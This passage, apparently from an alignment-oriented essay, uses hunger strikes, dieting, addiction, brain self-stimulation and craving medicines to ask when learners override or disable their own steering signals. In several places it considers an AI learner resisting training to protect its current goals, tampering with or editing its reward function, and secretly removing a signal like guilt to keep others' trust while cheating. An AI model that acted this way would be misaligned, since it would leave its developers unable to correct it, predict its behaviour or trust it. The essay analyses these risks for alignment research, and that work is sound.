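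Webb and colleagues' averages leave out the choice of situation. *Cut! that's a wrap* suggests that this may be the most powerful technique, but adds that few researchers have studied it within Gross's scheme. Thuillard and Dan-Glauser (2017), in *The regulatory effect of choice in Situation Selection*, showed 65 people unpleasant images they had chosen, and at other times imposed the same images on them. Participants felt less bad and sweated less when they had chosen, although their hearts reacted more strongly. Having a choice seems to help even when it doesn't change what people see.

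People who are better at controlling their thoughts are only slightly better at regulating their emotions. Psychologists call the first ability cognitive control, and it is part of what makes someone a strong planner. It includes updating information in mind, stopping an automatic response and switching between tasks. *Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of how the two are related, including 70 on reappraisal with 10,524 participants. People with better control reappraised slightly more often and more effectively, and they worried less. But every correlation was below 0.15, so differences in control accounted for less than 2.3 per cent of the variation between people in these outcomes. Suppression had no consistent relation to control. Laboratory tests may miss the kind of control that matters in daily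 life, and findings within the range of human ability are weak evidence about whether a far more capable planner would have more freedom from its emotions.

### Hunger strikes and diets

A hunger strike looks like the purest case of a person overriding hunger, because the striker could end the discomfort at any time by eating. Ten Irish prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981. According to The Irish Times' *Health of Palestine Action hunger strikers in UK deteriorating, supporters say* (2026), the shortest of these fasts lasted 46 days, and Bobby Sands survived for 66.

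The same article describes a hunger strike in British prisons by people awaiting trial for activities claimed by the protest group Palestine Action. One of them, Kamran Ahmed, had gone 58 days without food and been in hospital five times. He was afraid but kept refusing food, and told an interviewer that "being scared does not mean for one second I am not willing". He said that cookery programmes, his faith and the sound of protesters outside had kept him going. Ahmed and several others later called off their strike, and The Independent's *Palestine Action activist could die ‘within days’ after starting new thirst strike* reports that strikers claimed the government had met one of their key demands.

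Hunger strikers usually stop feeling hunger pangs after two or three days without food, according to guidance for Californian prisons that Live Science cites. *Hunger strike among detainees* (Gétaz, Rieder and colleagues, 2012) likewise lists hunger at the beginning and then a loss of appetite. *Hunger strikes* (Peel, 1997) contrasts this with long undernourishment, where people may drink water just to relieve their hunger. *Should Terminal Sedation Be Expanded to Individuals Who Choose to Die*, a paper on patients who stop eating and drinking at the end of life, notes that hunger persists in those who still take small amounts of food. After the first days, a striker mostly has to override weakness, dizziness, fear and stomach pain. About three-quarters of strikers in the studies Peel reviewed reported stomach pain.

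The famous strikes are also a biased sample. Padgett reports in *Palestine Action detainee rushed to hospital after 58 days of hunger strike* that, according to Britain's prisons minister, prisons had averaged more than 200 hunger strikes a year over five years. Gétaz and colleagues say that the medical situation rarely becomes severe. *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* (Reyes, 1998) draws on visits to prisoners for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many of the strikers Reyes met gave up after learning what fasting would do to them, and others quietly asked to move to the sick-bay, where they could eat again without losing face. Hunger strikes therefore show that some people can override their strongest signals until death, but not that most people can.

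Dieting is less dramatic but may be harder to sustain, because dieters keep eating and so keep feeling hungry. Anderson, Konz and colleagues (2001), in *Long-term weight-loss maintenance*, pooled 29 American studies and found that five years after a structured programme, people had kept off about 3 kilograms on average, less than a quarter of what they had lost. Part of the reason is that the hunger signal gets stronger. Sumithran, Prendergast and colleagues (2011), in *Long-Term Persistence of Hormonal Adaptations to Weight Loss*, put 50 overweight or obese people on a very low-calorie diet for ten weeks. A year later, those who stayed in the study were still hungrier than before the diet, and several of the hormones that regulate appetite had not returned to their old levels.

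Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, used a year-long trial of a diabetes drug to estimate how much appetite rises as people lose weight. The drug makes the body lose sugar in urine, so patients lost weight without directly noticing that they were losing energy. For every kilogram lost, they ate about 100 extra calories a day. By this estimate, someone who has lost five kilograms would want an extra 500 calories a day, about a meal's worth. The body also burns less energy after weight loss, but that effect was less than a third as large.

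The toy calculation in the first section gives a reason for the contrast. A hunger striker bears a severe penalty for weeks in pursuit of something very valuable. A dieter faces a modest penalty at more than 5,000 meals in five years, and gains little from resisting at any one of them. As the meals add up, resisting hunger becomes less attractive than reducing it, for example with a drug that suppresses appetite. Not everyone regains the weight, and cheap food and changed circumstances also matter, but most dieters who do regain it still want to be lighter and have lost control of their eating.

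### Wanting to be moved by something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a biscuit. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug to understand them better, but does not want to take it. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that produces action. He thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

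Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same craving and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by the desire to abstain, and feels overpowered by the craving. The willing addict is happy with the craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The two may behave identically, but only the unwilling addict would switch off the craving if that were possible. To predict whether a learner will disable a signal, we therefore need to know what it wants to be moved by as well as how it currently behaves.

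The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still just a desire. If an addict has a craving and also wishes to be rid of it, we need some reason to treat the wish as the person's real view and the craving as foreign to them. Frankfurt replied that once people commit decisively to one of their desires, there is no point in asking about higher levels. Critics have doubted that this answers Watson, since the commitment might come from a drive the person never chose.

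The economist Thomas Schelling treated self-control as a contest between two people who take turns being in charge. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), he recalls that as a boy he admired a polar explorer who had hardened himself against the cold, and decided to do the same by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision at bedtime, when he was warm. In the night he woke up freezing, too cold to get out and fetch the blanket, and resolved to keep it on the bed the following night. But at the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and because he chose first, he won every time.

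Schelling's later examples include women in labour who ask their doctors not to provide anaesthetic gas, even for optional use, because they expect to use it if it is within reach and don't want to be able to. Unlike Brand's volunteers, who kept the wire within reach, these women ask someone else to make the gas unavailable in advance. Hunger strikers can do something similar by signing instructions to refuse treatment while they are still competent to decide. Gétaz and colleagues recommend such documents but warn that they may lock the striker into a radical position. In the Irish strikes, families could request treatment once a prisoner could no longer refuse it, and Reyes writes that some strikers told their families they would never forgive them for doing so.

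George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, explained why people might need such measures even if nothing about their situation changes. In experiments, people and animals often value a delayed reward roughly according to the formula

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1 per day, and someone can have either a reward of 50 or, three days after that, a reward of 100. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one is worth 100/14, or about 7.1. The person plans to wait. When the smaller reward is available at once, it is worth 50 and the larger one only 25, so the person takes it. The preference flips two days beforehand. With a constant percentage discount per day, the ratio between the two values would stay the same and the flip would never happen.

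Ainslie thought that willpower consists largely of personal rules. A dieter who sees today's cake as a precedent is choosing between eating cake every time and refusing it every time. If the choice in the example comes up every day, a person who decides for fourteen days at once, starting today, still slightly prefers the smaller rewards, but one who decides for fifteen days prefers to wait. The method needs no outside help, but it depends on the person believing that a lapse today makes later lapses likely. A dieter who can find an exception, such as a birthday, can eat the cake without breaking the rule.

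Byrnes sees productivity hacks as ways to manage one's own future signals, so they belong with these tactics. For example, a writer who promises a colleague a draft by Friday has arranged to feel ashamed on Thursday night if it isn't finished. A reader, Charlie Steiner, commented that this sounded like a bad thing for an AI to be able to do. Byrnes thought such a system might still be safe to use, because one with the right motivation would not want to undermine its signals. The writer's case is encouraging in one respect, because the promise works only if the writer can still feel shame.

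### Emotions that help because people cannot remove them

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason why a learner might be better off if it could not control some of its signals. In his example from *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the owner cares only about money, he won't go to court, and a thief who knows this can steal safely. If people know that the owner gets angry enough to go to court at a loss, they will leave the briefcase alone and he will seldom have to go.

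Guilt similarly helps people earn trust. Two people may want to start a business in which each could cheat without being caught. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat makes a better partner than someone who would only calculate the risk, and so gets more opportunities. Frank called this a solution to the commitment problem, because the emotion gives people a reason to keep a commitment even when doing so is not in their material interest.

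The argument works only if other people can recognise the emotion and its owner can't turn it off at the decisive moment. Once the briefcase is gone, the owner would save $300 by calming down. If he could do so at will, the thief would expect it and the anger would deter nobody. Frank argued that emotions are hard to fake, citing blushing and facial muscles that few people can move deliberately. In experiments, he and his colleagues also found that people who had talked to strangers for half an hour could predict better than chance which of those strangers would cheat in a game played for money.

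But people can partly control guilt and anger. They reinterpret what they did until it no longer seems wrong, and the effects Webb and colleagues found suggest that this sometimes helps. A skilled actor could also win trust without feeling any guilt. Frank accepted that honest and dishonest people would coexist, because checking everyone carefully isn't worth the effort when most people are honest. His argument explains how an uncontrollable emotion could benefit the person who has it, but it doesn't establish that guilt or anger evolved for this reason.

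If Frank is right, a learner that disables its guilt can lose the partners who relied on it. That loss would increase *k* in the toy calculation, but only if others could tell that the guilt was gone. A learner that could remove its guilt secretly would keep their trust and be free to cheat. So a learner that benefits from such a signal has reason to want it made permanent beforehand, but much less reason to leave it alone later if it can still be removed.

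### One signal against another

In all these people, one signal may simply be defeating another, rather than a planner holding out against its signals. The writer who finishes a dull draft to avoid shame is still acting on an innate drive. Byrnes proposes an innate signal called Approval Reward, which responds to what friends and idols would think. If it exists, even a considered wish to resist hunger or fear may come from an innate signal, as the hunger and fear do. Watson's complaint about second-order desires would then have a biological basis.

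Hunger strikes fit this reading well. Reyes describes group leaders who "volunteer" someone for the fast, fellow prisoners who observe the striker, and guards who watch for weakness and whose taunts may keep a man from compromising when he otherwise might have. Ahmed mentioned the sound of supporters outside the prison. Even Byrnes's vow to keep caring about the world, by altering the brain if necessary, may have such a source. Byrnes wondered whether the goals worth protecting in this way are those directed at the outside world or those that are "socially-praiseworthy" and important to one's self-image. The commenter Pongo doubted the first explanation. Helping more people form lasting relationships is a goal directed at the outside world, but Pongo would want to revise it if the evidence went against it.

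A signal can help to create a goal without being needed to maintain it. A child may learn honesty because adults praise it, and still return a lost wallet decades later when nobody is watching. Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer, refused to fight for Nazi Germany although his neighbours, his priest and his bishop all urged him to reconsider. The authorities beheaded him in 1943, and many in his village went on thinking he had abandoned his family for nothing. If living people's approval had controlled what he did, he would have agreed to fight.

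Jägerstätter may have wanted the approval of God, or of the martyrs he read about, as a defender of the approval theory can argue. Byrnes's proposal does allow for imagined judges. But a theory that allows for any imagined judge is compatible with every sacrifice anyone makes, and it doesn't by itself explain why this judge outweighed everyone Jägerstätter knew. The obvious explanation is what he believed about the war and his duty. Even if an innate signal motivated him, his reasoning determined what it motivated him to do.

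It is unclear how long a goal can control behaviour without any reward to support it. Jägerstätter held out for months in prison, and the Irish strikers for weeks. Dieters often keep their reasons for years while they gradually return to their old eating habits, which suggests that people can still want a goal after it has lost most of its influence on what they do. The evidence supports a limited kind of freedom. By reflecting, people can choose which of their signals to act on, use one to counter another, and keep to a decision through a period when nearly every signal opposes it. They find it much harder to resist a moderate signal that never stops.

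A trained AI might have similar trouble for a different reason. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tentatively describes willpower as a contest between a planner, which people identify with, and older instincts. The winner depends partly on hard-coded rules and partly on which side has been reinforced more in the past. He suggests that training could produce the same arrangement in an AI, which would first learn quick reflexes that work well enough and later develop a planner on top of them. The planner would start out worse than the reflexes at most things, so the AI would learn to rely on the reflexes, and in some situations it might keep doing so even after the planner became better. Such an AI could form a plan and then fail to carry it out.

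Alexander expects this to be temporary, since further training should favour the planner as it improves. The comparison with people is also loose. The reflexes he describes come from the AI's own training, so the AI could outgrow a bad habit once the planner did better without it. Hunger comes from a system that the dieter's learning cannot rewrite, and it persists even after a year of keeping the weight off.

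## Drug use: refusal, addiction and medicines that change cravings

Drugs can chemically change the signals that steer behavior, without going through a person's beliefs. Dieters, for example, cannot reason themselves out of hunger, but they can now inject a drug that reduces it. Some people refuse a drug because they do not want to start craving it. Others take it for pleasure, and some of them later take a second drug to make the first less attractive.

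### Refusing a drug so as not to want it

Some people refuse a drug because they fear addiction, which was the first section's example of avoidance. Byrnes calls this a prototypical failure of inner alignment in humans. These people use the goals they already have to judge the goal the drug would give them.

A later essay by Byrnes, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), explains this in terms of reinforcement learning. In the systems it discusses, a reward function scores what has happened, and a value function learns from those scores to estimate how good a plan would be. The planner relies on this estimate because an act that hasn't happened yet has earned no reward. Someone who has never smoked may give cigarettes a low value because of the expense, the cough and the difficulty of giving up. Smoking a few packets would bring reward and raise the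 estimate, but the person never buys the first one because their current estimate is low.

Refusing the drug is a failure only from the perspective of Byrnes's imaginary alien, who wanted people to take it. Nicotine happens to activate receptors that evolved for other purposes, and a person who refuses it and lives longer is probably more successful in evolutionary terms than a smoker. AI developers would be in the alien's position if they built a reward to teach a system something and the system avoided the lesson.

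Byrnes calls this behaviour "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), and gives the example that he has never tried cigarettes. A learner can do this only if it understands its own situation well enough to predict how an experience would change it. For the programmer, the behaviour is good if the learner's present desires are good and bad if they need correcting, but the learner has the same reason for it in both cases.

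But people may have simpler reasons for refusing. Cigarettes also cause cancer, and heroin is illegal and can kill, so most refusals don't show that people object to the new desire itself. Byrnes gives a clearer but hypothetical example, in which a man leads a disarmament project that is making steady progress. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He declines because the project would suffer if he stopped caring about it. The offer would do him no other harm, so his only reason to refuse is to protect what he wants now.

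People don't defend all their desires in this way. Byrnes points out that they often look back on decades of changing desires and think they grew wiser. He therefore treats protecting present goals as a strong default, but not as inevitable, even for a smart and ambitious agent. People seem to refuse mainly the desires that would compete with something they care about.

Refusal also depends on other people's experience. A person can study addiction safely only because others became addicted first. A learner with no predecessors would find out what the signal does only after being changed by it. Byrnes suggests that designers might prevent such refusal by steering an AI in response to what it imagines as well as what it does.

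A person who only wanted whatever the brain rewards would have no such reason to refuse drugs. Byrnes considers hedonism the closest human equivalent of a learner that has fully adopted its steering signal as its goal. Byrnes would not want to build an AI like that because it would have a motive to produce the signal directly.

### Electrodes in the reward circuits

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats turn on the current by pressing a lever. One rat, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters cut off the current, the rat almost stopped pressing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as a real case of an agent interfering with its own reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

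Later experiments showed that this depended on how much time the rats had. Routtenberg and Lindy reported in 1965 that some rats that could get food for only an hour a day spent that hour pressing for current, and starved. But when Valenstein and Beer gave rats food and current around the clock for weeks, the rats kept eating enough to maintain their weight.

The few human cases of brain self-stimulation come from people with serious medical or psychiatric problems. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a 24-year-old man, called B-19, a button that stimulated the septal area of his brain. The man pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. The experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation.

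Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a more revealing case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain, and it also gave her erotic sensations. She eventually stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to make it stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

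She kept using the device even though she understood what it was doing to her. That understanding led her to ask for the kind of outside restraint that Schelling described, but it also helped her increase the current, which no rat could have done.

### Choosing something else

Rats in a bare cage with one lever have little to do but press it. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice of two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats sampled each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Of the rats tested, 94 per cent preferred the sweet water, and the group as a whole clearly preferred it by the second day.

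Lenoir and colleagues tried to reverse the result. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and separately delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, longer than the 6 seconds or so that cocaine took to act. The rats still preferred the saccharin. In another test, 11 rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days. Their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams, and such a rise is a standard sign of addiction in rats. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and saccharin, none of them preferred cocaine.

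Cocaine raises dopamine in the brain's reward circuits far more than sugar does, yet the rats chose saccharin over cocaine, so rats do not automatically prefer a drug that acts on those circuits directly. But saccharin also exploits the reward system, though more mildly, because it tastes sweet without providing calories. The rats chose sugar over cocaine just as readily, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they cared whether the sweetness came with calories. The saccharin result therefore shows that they preferred one artificial pleasure to another, not that they prefer real rewards.

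The preference also depends on effort. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment that gradually raised the number of lever presses needed for sweet water, up to 16 times the number for cocaine, until the rats switched to cocaine. Monkeys may be more susceptible to cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues cite studies in which most monkeys chose high doses of it over dry food even while losing a lot of weight, and one in which all the monkeys chose the highest dose over a sugar pellet.

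In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and the company of another rat. One lever gave the drug and the other opened a door to the second rat, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by NIDA, the American drug-research institute where the team worked. The rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. They chose company less reliably when it was delayed or came with a punishment.

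Rats that gave up methamphetamine for company also craved it less later. The researchers measured craving by counting how often a rat pressed the drug lever in half an hour. Among rats that had simply lost access to the drug, presses rose between the first day of abstinence and day 15, from about 25 to 38 in females and from about 15 to 35 in males. Among rats that had chosen company, presses stayed at about 20 for both sexes. Having something better to do may therefore keep a craving from growing.

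Company is also a steering signal, however. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) found that rats would work to activate the neurons that had been activated when they spent time with young rats, so an artificial version of company could capture them too. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* concludes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have broader choices. This is good evidence that capture is not inevitable, but little evidence about animals whose only alternatives are poor.

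Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it. Two large American surveys estimated the share who do. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) asked people whether they had ever met the criteria for dependence, while Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated the chance that a user would meet them at some point in life.

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
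|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The surveys differed in their methods, including whom they counted as users, so the gap for tobacco does not mean it became twice as addictive. They also missed people whose addiction had killed them, and people who try heroin are not typical of the population. Even so, most cocaine and heroin users in the surveys had felt the drug's reward without organising their lives around it.

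American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam and then went home are a human parallel to the rats that changed cages. Lee Robins and colleagues found that about a fifth of the enlisted men became addicted there. Only 5 per cent of those men relapsed into addiction within ten months of returning home, and 12 per cent within three years. Home offered families, jobs and other things to do, but heroin was also harder to get and the fighting was over, so nobody knows how much the better alternatives contributed.

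### Medicines that act on a craving

A person who is already addicted can no longer prevent the craving by refusing the first dose, but may be able to weaken it with medicine. Byrnes gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone. He thinks both are essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their value function.

A patient who takes naltrexone disables part of the brain's reward signal until the medicine wears off. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that heroin acts on, so a dose of heroin produces little or no pleasure. It can also make alcohol less rewarding, because alcohol causes the brain to release its own opioids, which act on the same receptors.

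Disulfiram works differently, by changing the consequence of drinking. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that it normally breaks down quickly. Disulfiram blocks the enzyme responsible, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon becomes flushed and sick, with a pounding heart. The drug leaves the pleasure of alcohol and the dislike of nausea intact, so it is closer to Schelling's arrangements for binding oneself in advance than to an edited reward function.

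The evidence for disulfiram supports this reading. Skinner and colleagues (2014) pooled 22 trials and found that it helped when patients knew what they were taking, but not when they didn't. This fits a deterrent better than a medicine that reduces craving, because a patient on a placebo who might be taking disulfiram has almost as much reason to avoid alcohol as one who is taking it.

Some newer medicines imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases during meals. They slow stomach emptying and act on brain receptors that influence appetite and reward. Doctors first used them for diabetes and then for obesity. Patients taking them to lose weight reported losing interest in alcohol too, and researchers began to test whether the effect was real.

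Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment for their drinking. All were offered talking therapy. Half also received weekly injections of semaglutide, a GLP-1 medicine, and the other half received placebo injections. Patients wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that a click from the pen would not reveal which they were getting. At the start, they drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. After 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with placebo. The difference, adjusted for earlier drinking, was about 14 points, or four days a month.

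Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 people who were not trying to drink less.

| | Klausen and colleagues | Hendershot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | 26 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Highest weekly dose | 2.4 mg | 1.0 mg |
| Craving, compared with placebo | Lower | Lower |
| Heavy drinking days | Fewer | Fewer over time |
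| Days with any drinking | No clear difference | No difference |

The smaller trial especially helps distinguish weaker craving from stronger self-control. In a laboratory bar session, participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide did not change how long they waited, but among those who drank, people on semaglutide drank less. They seem to have wanted less alcohol without becoming better at resisting it, though only 25 people provided complete data on how much they drank.

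Results for semaglutide tablets and for smoking are mixed. Kelley (2026) reports that the tablets also reduced craving and heavy drinking. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, add that the tablets did not clearly reduce craving in response to alcohol cues, which was the trial's main measure. Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* cautions that the findings may not apply to people who drink for relief instead of reward. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, semaglutide reduced smoking more than placebo did, but the 31 in Klausen and colleagues' trial showed no clear difference.

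How the medicine reduces drinking is also uncertain. Nausea affected 57 per cent of Klausen and colleagues' semaglutide patients and 7 per cent of those on placebo, so many could probably guess which treatment they were getting. Feeling sick can also put people off drinking without changing any reward signal. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it was mostly temporary. Singh and Das consider the question unresolved, along with the possibility that people drank less because they felt full sooner. A blood marker of alcohol fell with semaglutide but did not change with placebo. This supports the difference between the groups, but the placebo group may have improved less than they reported.

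If the effect holds up, it may be larger than that of older medicines. Klausen and colleagues cite an analysis in which long-acting naltrexone injections prevented only about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month. They estimate that doctors would need to treat about four people with semaglutide for one more to move down two levels on the World Health Organization's scale of risky drinking, compared with seven or more for approved medicines. These comparisons use different trials with different patients, and nobody has yet shown that the benefit lasts after treatment ends.

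### Stopping the medicine

A person who takes naltrexone tablets has to keep choosing to take them. Minozzi and colleagues (2011) reviewed trials of the tablets for opioid addiction and found that only 28 per cent of patients stayed in treatment. Naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids, but a patient who wants heroin can skip a tablet and wait for the block to wear off. Injections that last a month help because the patient makes the decision less often.

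People also stop taking medicines that reduce appetite, even though the medicines weaken the desire that might tempt them to stop. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) followed about 125,000 overweight or obese American adults who had started a GLP-1 medicine. Within a year, 65 per cent of those without diabetes and 47 per cent of those with it had stopped. Cost and side effects are obvious reasons, and people who lost more weight were less likely to stop. Hunger usually returns after treatment ends. In an extension of a major semaglutide trial, participants regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year of stopping.

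Clinical trials vary widely in how many patients finish. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of 127 patients finished an earlier trial of exenatide, another GLP-1 medicine, for alcohol problems. Klausen and colleagues kept 81 per cent of their patients. Six people dropped out of the semaglutide group, four of them because of side effects. Fourteen left the placebo group, five of them because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. Those five may have wanted it for their weight as much as for their drinking, but they made an effort to get a medicine that weakens an internal signal.

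Hendershot and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans with alcohol use disorder take medicine for it, and blame stigma, limited awareness and the small number of approved treatments. In NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), George Koob, who directs the American institute for alcohol research and co-wrote the Danish trial's paper, describes the existing medicines as “vastly underutilized”. Some drinkers may also not want to lose the craving, like Frankfurt's willing addict.

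### Repairing hunger or rejecting it

Someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight is using intelligence, mostly other people's, to weaken hunger, one of the oldest steering signals. Whether this counts as rejecting hunger depends on what hunger is for. If its purpose is to keep the body supplied with energy, then hunger that leads to harmful overeating when food is cheap is badly adjusted, and reducing it restores its function. But if evolution favoured people who ate whenever they could because famine might follow, the signal is working as it always has and the patient is overriding it.

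Evolution had no intentions that could settle the matter, but we can ask what patients would do if they had complete control over their hunger. Those who wanted it well adjusted would reduce it to suit their needs but keep some, while those who rejected it would turn it off. Klausen and colleagues counted loss of appetite as a side effect and recorded it in 19 of 54 patients on semaglutide, compared with 8 of 54 on placebo. The patients' doctors, at least, considered appetite worth keeping. A slim person who takes the medicine to become even thinner is a harder case, because their hunger was already regulating their eating well.

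The case for repair is stronger with naltrexone. The brain's opioids evolved long before anyone refined heroin, which produces their effects without whatever normally brings them about. A patient who takes naltrexone disables the opioid signal so that heroin can no longer mimic it. Both drugs circumvent the signal, in opposing ways, but naltrexone comes closer to protecting its original purpose, even while blocking it.

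Patients' good intentions would not reassure a designer much, though. The alien who wanted people to take the drug would see the naltrexone patient as a saboteur. An AI might likewise believe it was correcting a faulty signal when its programmers had meant the signal to work exactly as it did. Byrnes objects to agents editing their own reward functions because the programmers can then no longer easily predict what the agents will try to do, even if the agents sincerely want to improve those functions.

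### What better understanding changes

The history of smoking gives some support to the idea that people work around a signal more as they understand it better. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, shortly after the government's first major warning about cancer, and about 12 per cent did in 2022. Knowing what cigarettes do gave people a reason not to start, but taxes, smoking bans and changing social norms also contributed to the decline, and many people were avoiding the disease more than the craving.

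Understanding how drugs work has also made addiction easier. People chewed coca leaves for thousands of years before chemists isolated cocaine and doctors invented the hypodermic syringe, which together delivered a much stronger reward much faster. Similar pharmacology later produced naltrexone, which can reduce cravings. Knowing how a signal works gives people more ways around it, and which ones they use depends on what they want and what else their lives offer.

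The low use of medicines is harder to explain if understanding a signal simply leads people to circumvent it. One explanation is that a medicine has a drawback every time it is taken. The toy calculation in the first section assumed that a learner loses *k* only once, when it disables a signal, so disabling it is always worthwhile if the learner's future is long enough. Suppose instead that a medicine removes the signal completely, but the learner loses *r* on each of *n* occasions. The learner then gets *n*(*g* − *r*) from taking the medicine, compared with *n*(*g* − *c*) for overriding the signal and 0 for complying. The medicine is the best choice only if *r* is smaller than both *g* and *c*, however many occasions there are. With *g* = 3 and *c* = 5, as before, a medicine with *r* = 2 is worth taking for any number of occasions, and one with *r* = 4 is never worth taking.

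This would explain why many people give up a medicine that works, and it predicts that more will continue as tablets replace injections and prices and side effects fall. A single treatment that permanently reduced hunger would test the original calculation better. Gastric bypass already comes close, because it changes the release of gut hormones, including GLP-1, and usually reduces appetite for years. Only about 1 per cent of eligible Americans have weight-loss surgery in a given year. But surgery has a large *k*, and many people cannot afford it or never hear of it from a doctor, so few of those who go without have deliberately chosen to keep their hunger.

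## The prefrontal cortex and the dopamine signal that trains it

Cocaine and heroin both raise levels of dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release. In the standard theory, short bursts and dips of dopamine are a teaching signal. They reflect how much better or worse things are going than expected, and they strengthen or weaken the connections between neurons accordingly. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the size of the signal is

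*δ* = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived and *V* is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come. A person who unexpectedly finds £10 gets a *δ* of 10, and one who knew that the money was there gets 0.

Dopamine reaches the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people rely on for planning. So a simple signal seems to train a sophisticated planner throughout a person's life.

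### A network that learns after its training stops

Recordings from monkeys show that neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, which is most of what a reinforcement learner needs. The region therefore seems to have a learning system of its own. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposed that dopamine creates this second system. Over many related tasks, dopamine gradually adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, until activity in the region can learn a new task within a few tries.

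The DeepMind team tested the idea on a simulated recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, giving it a memory. The network also received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. The simplest task was a two-armed bandit, in which the network repeatedly chose left or right and had to discover how likely each side was to give a reward. These probabilities changed from one game to the next.

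Suppose one side pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and a player doesn't know which is which. The player can judge which side is better by updating only a running tally of the odds during the game. A win is three times as likely on the better side, so a win on the left makes the odds 3 to 1 that left is better. If left then loses, the odds return to even. The player tries right and loses, which makes the odds 3 to 1 for left again, and another win on the left makes them 9 to 1. The player should now stay on the left, where the chance of winning is about 70 per cent.

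A trained network can keep such a tally in its activity. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a series of bandits, froze all its connections, and then gave it new bandits. It tried both sides and settled on the better one, taking longer when the probabilities were close. It did about as well as standard algorithms designed for the problem. The team had first run these simulations for *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). The closely related *RL²* (2016) also found that a trained network performed nearly as well on new problems as human-designed algorithms.

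The second learner can work differently from the process that produced it. In one task, the probabilities were stable for a while and then kept switching. The frozen network revised its estimates faster in the unstable periods, as people do. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train it.

Another simulation copied an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After six tries, Harlow replaced both objects. Practised monkeys needed only one try to learn which new object hid the food. Some of the simulated networks learned to do the same with pictures, but only 14 of the 50 that the team trained reached the highest level of performance.

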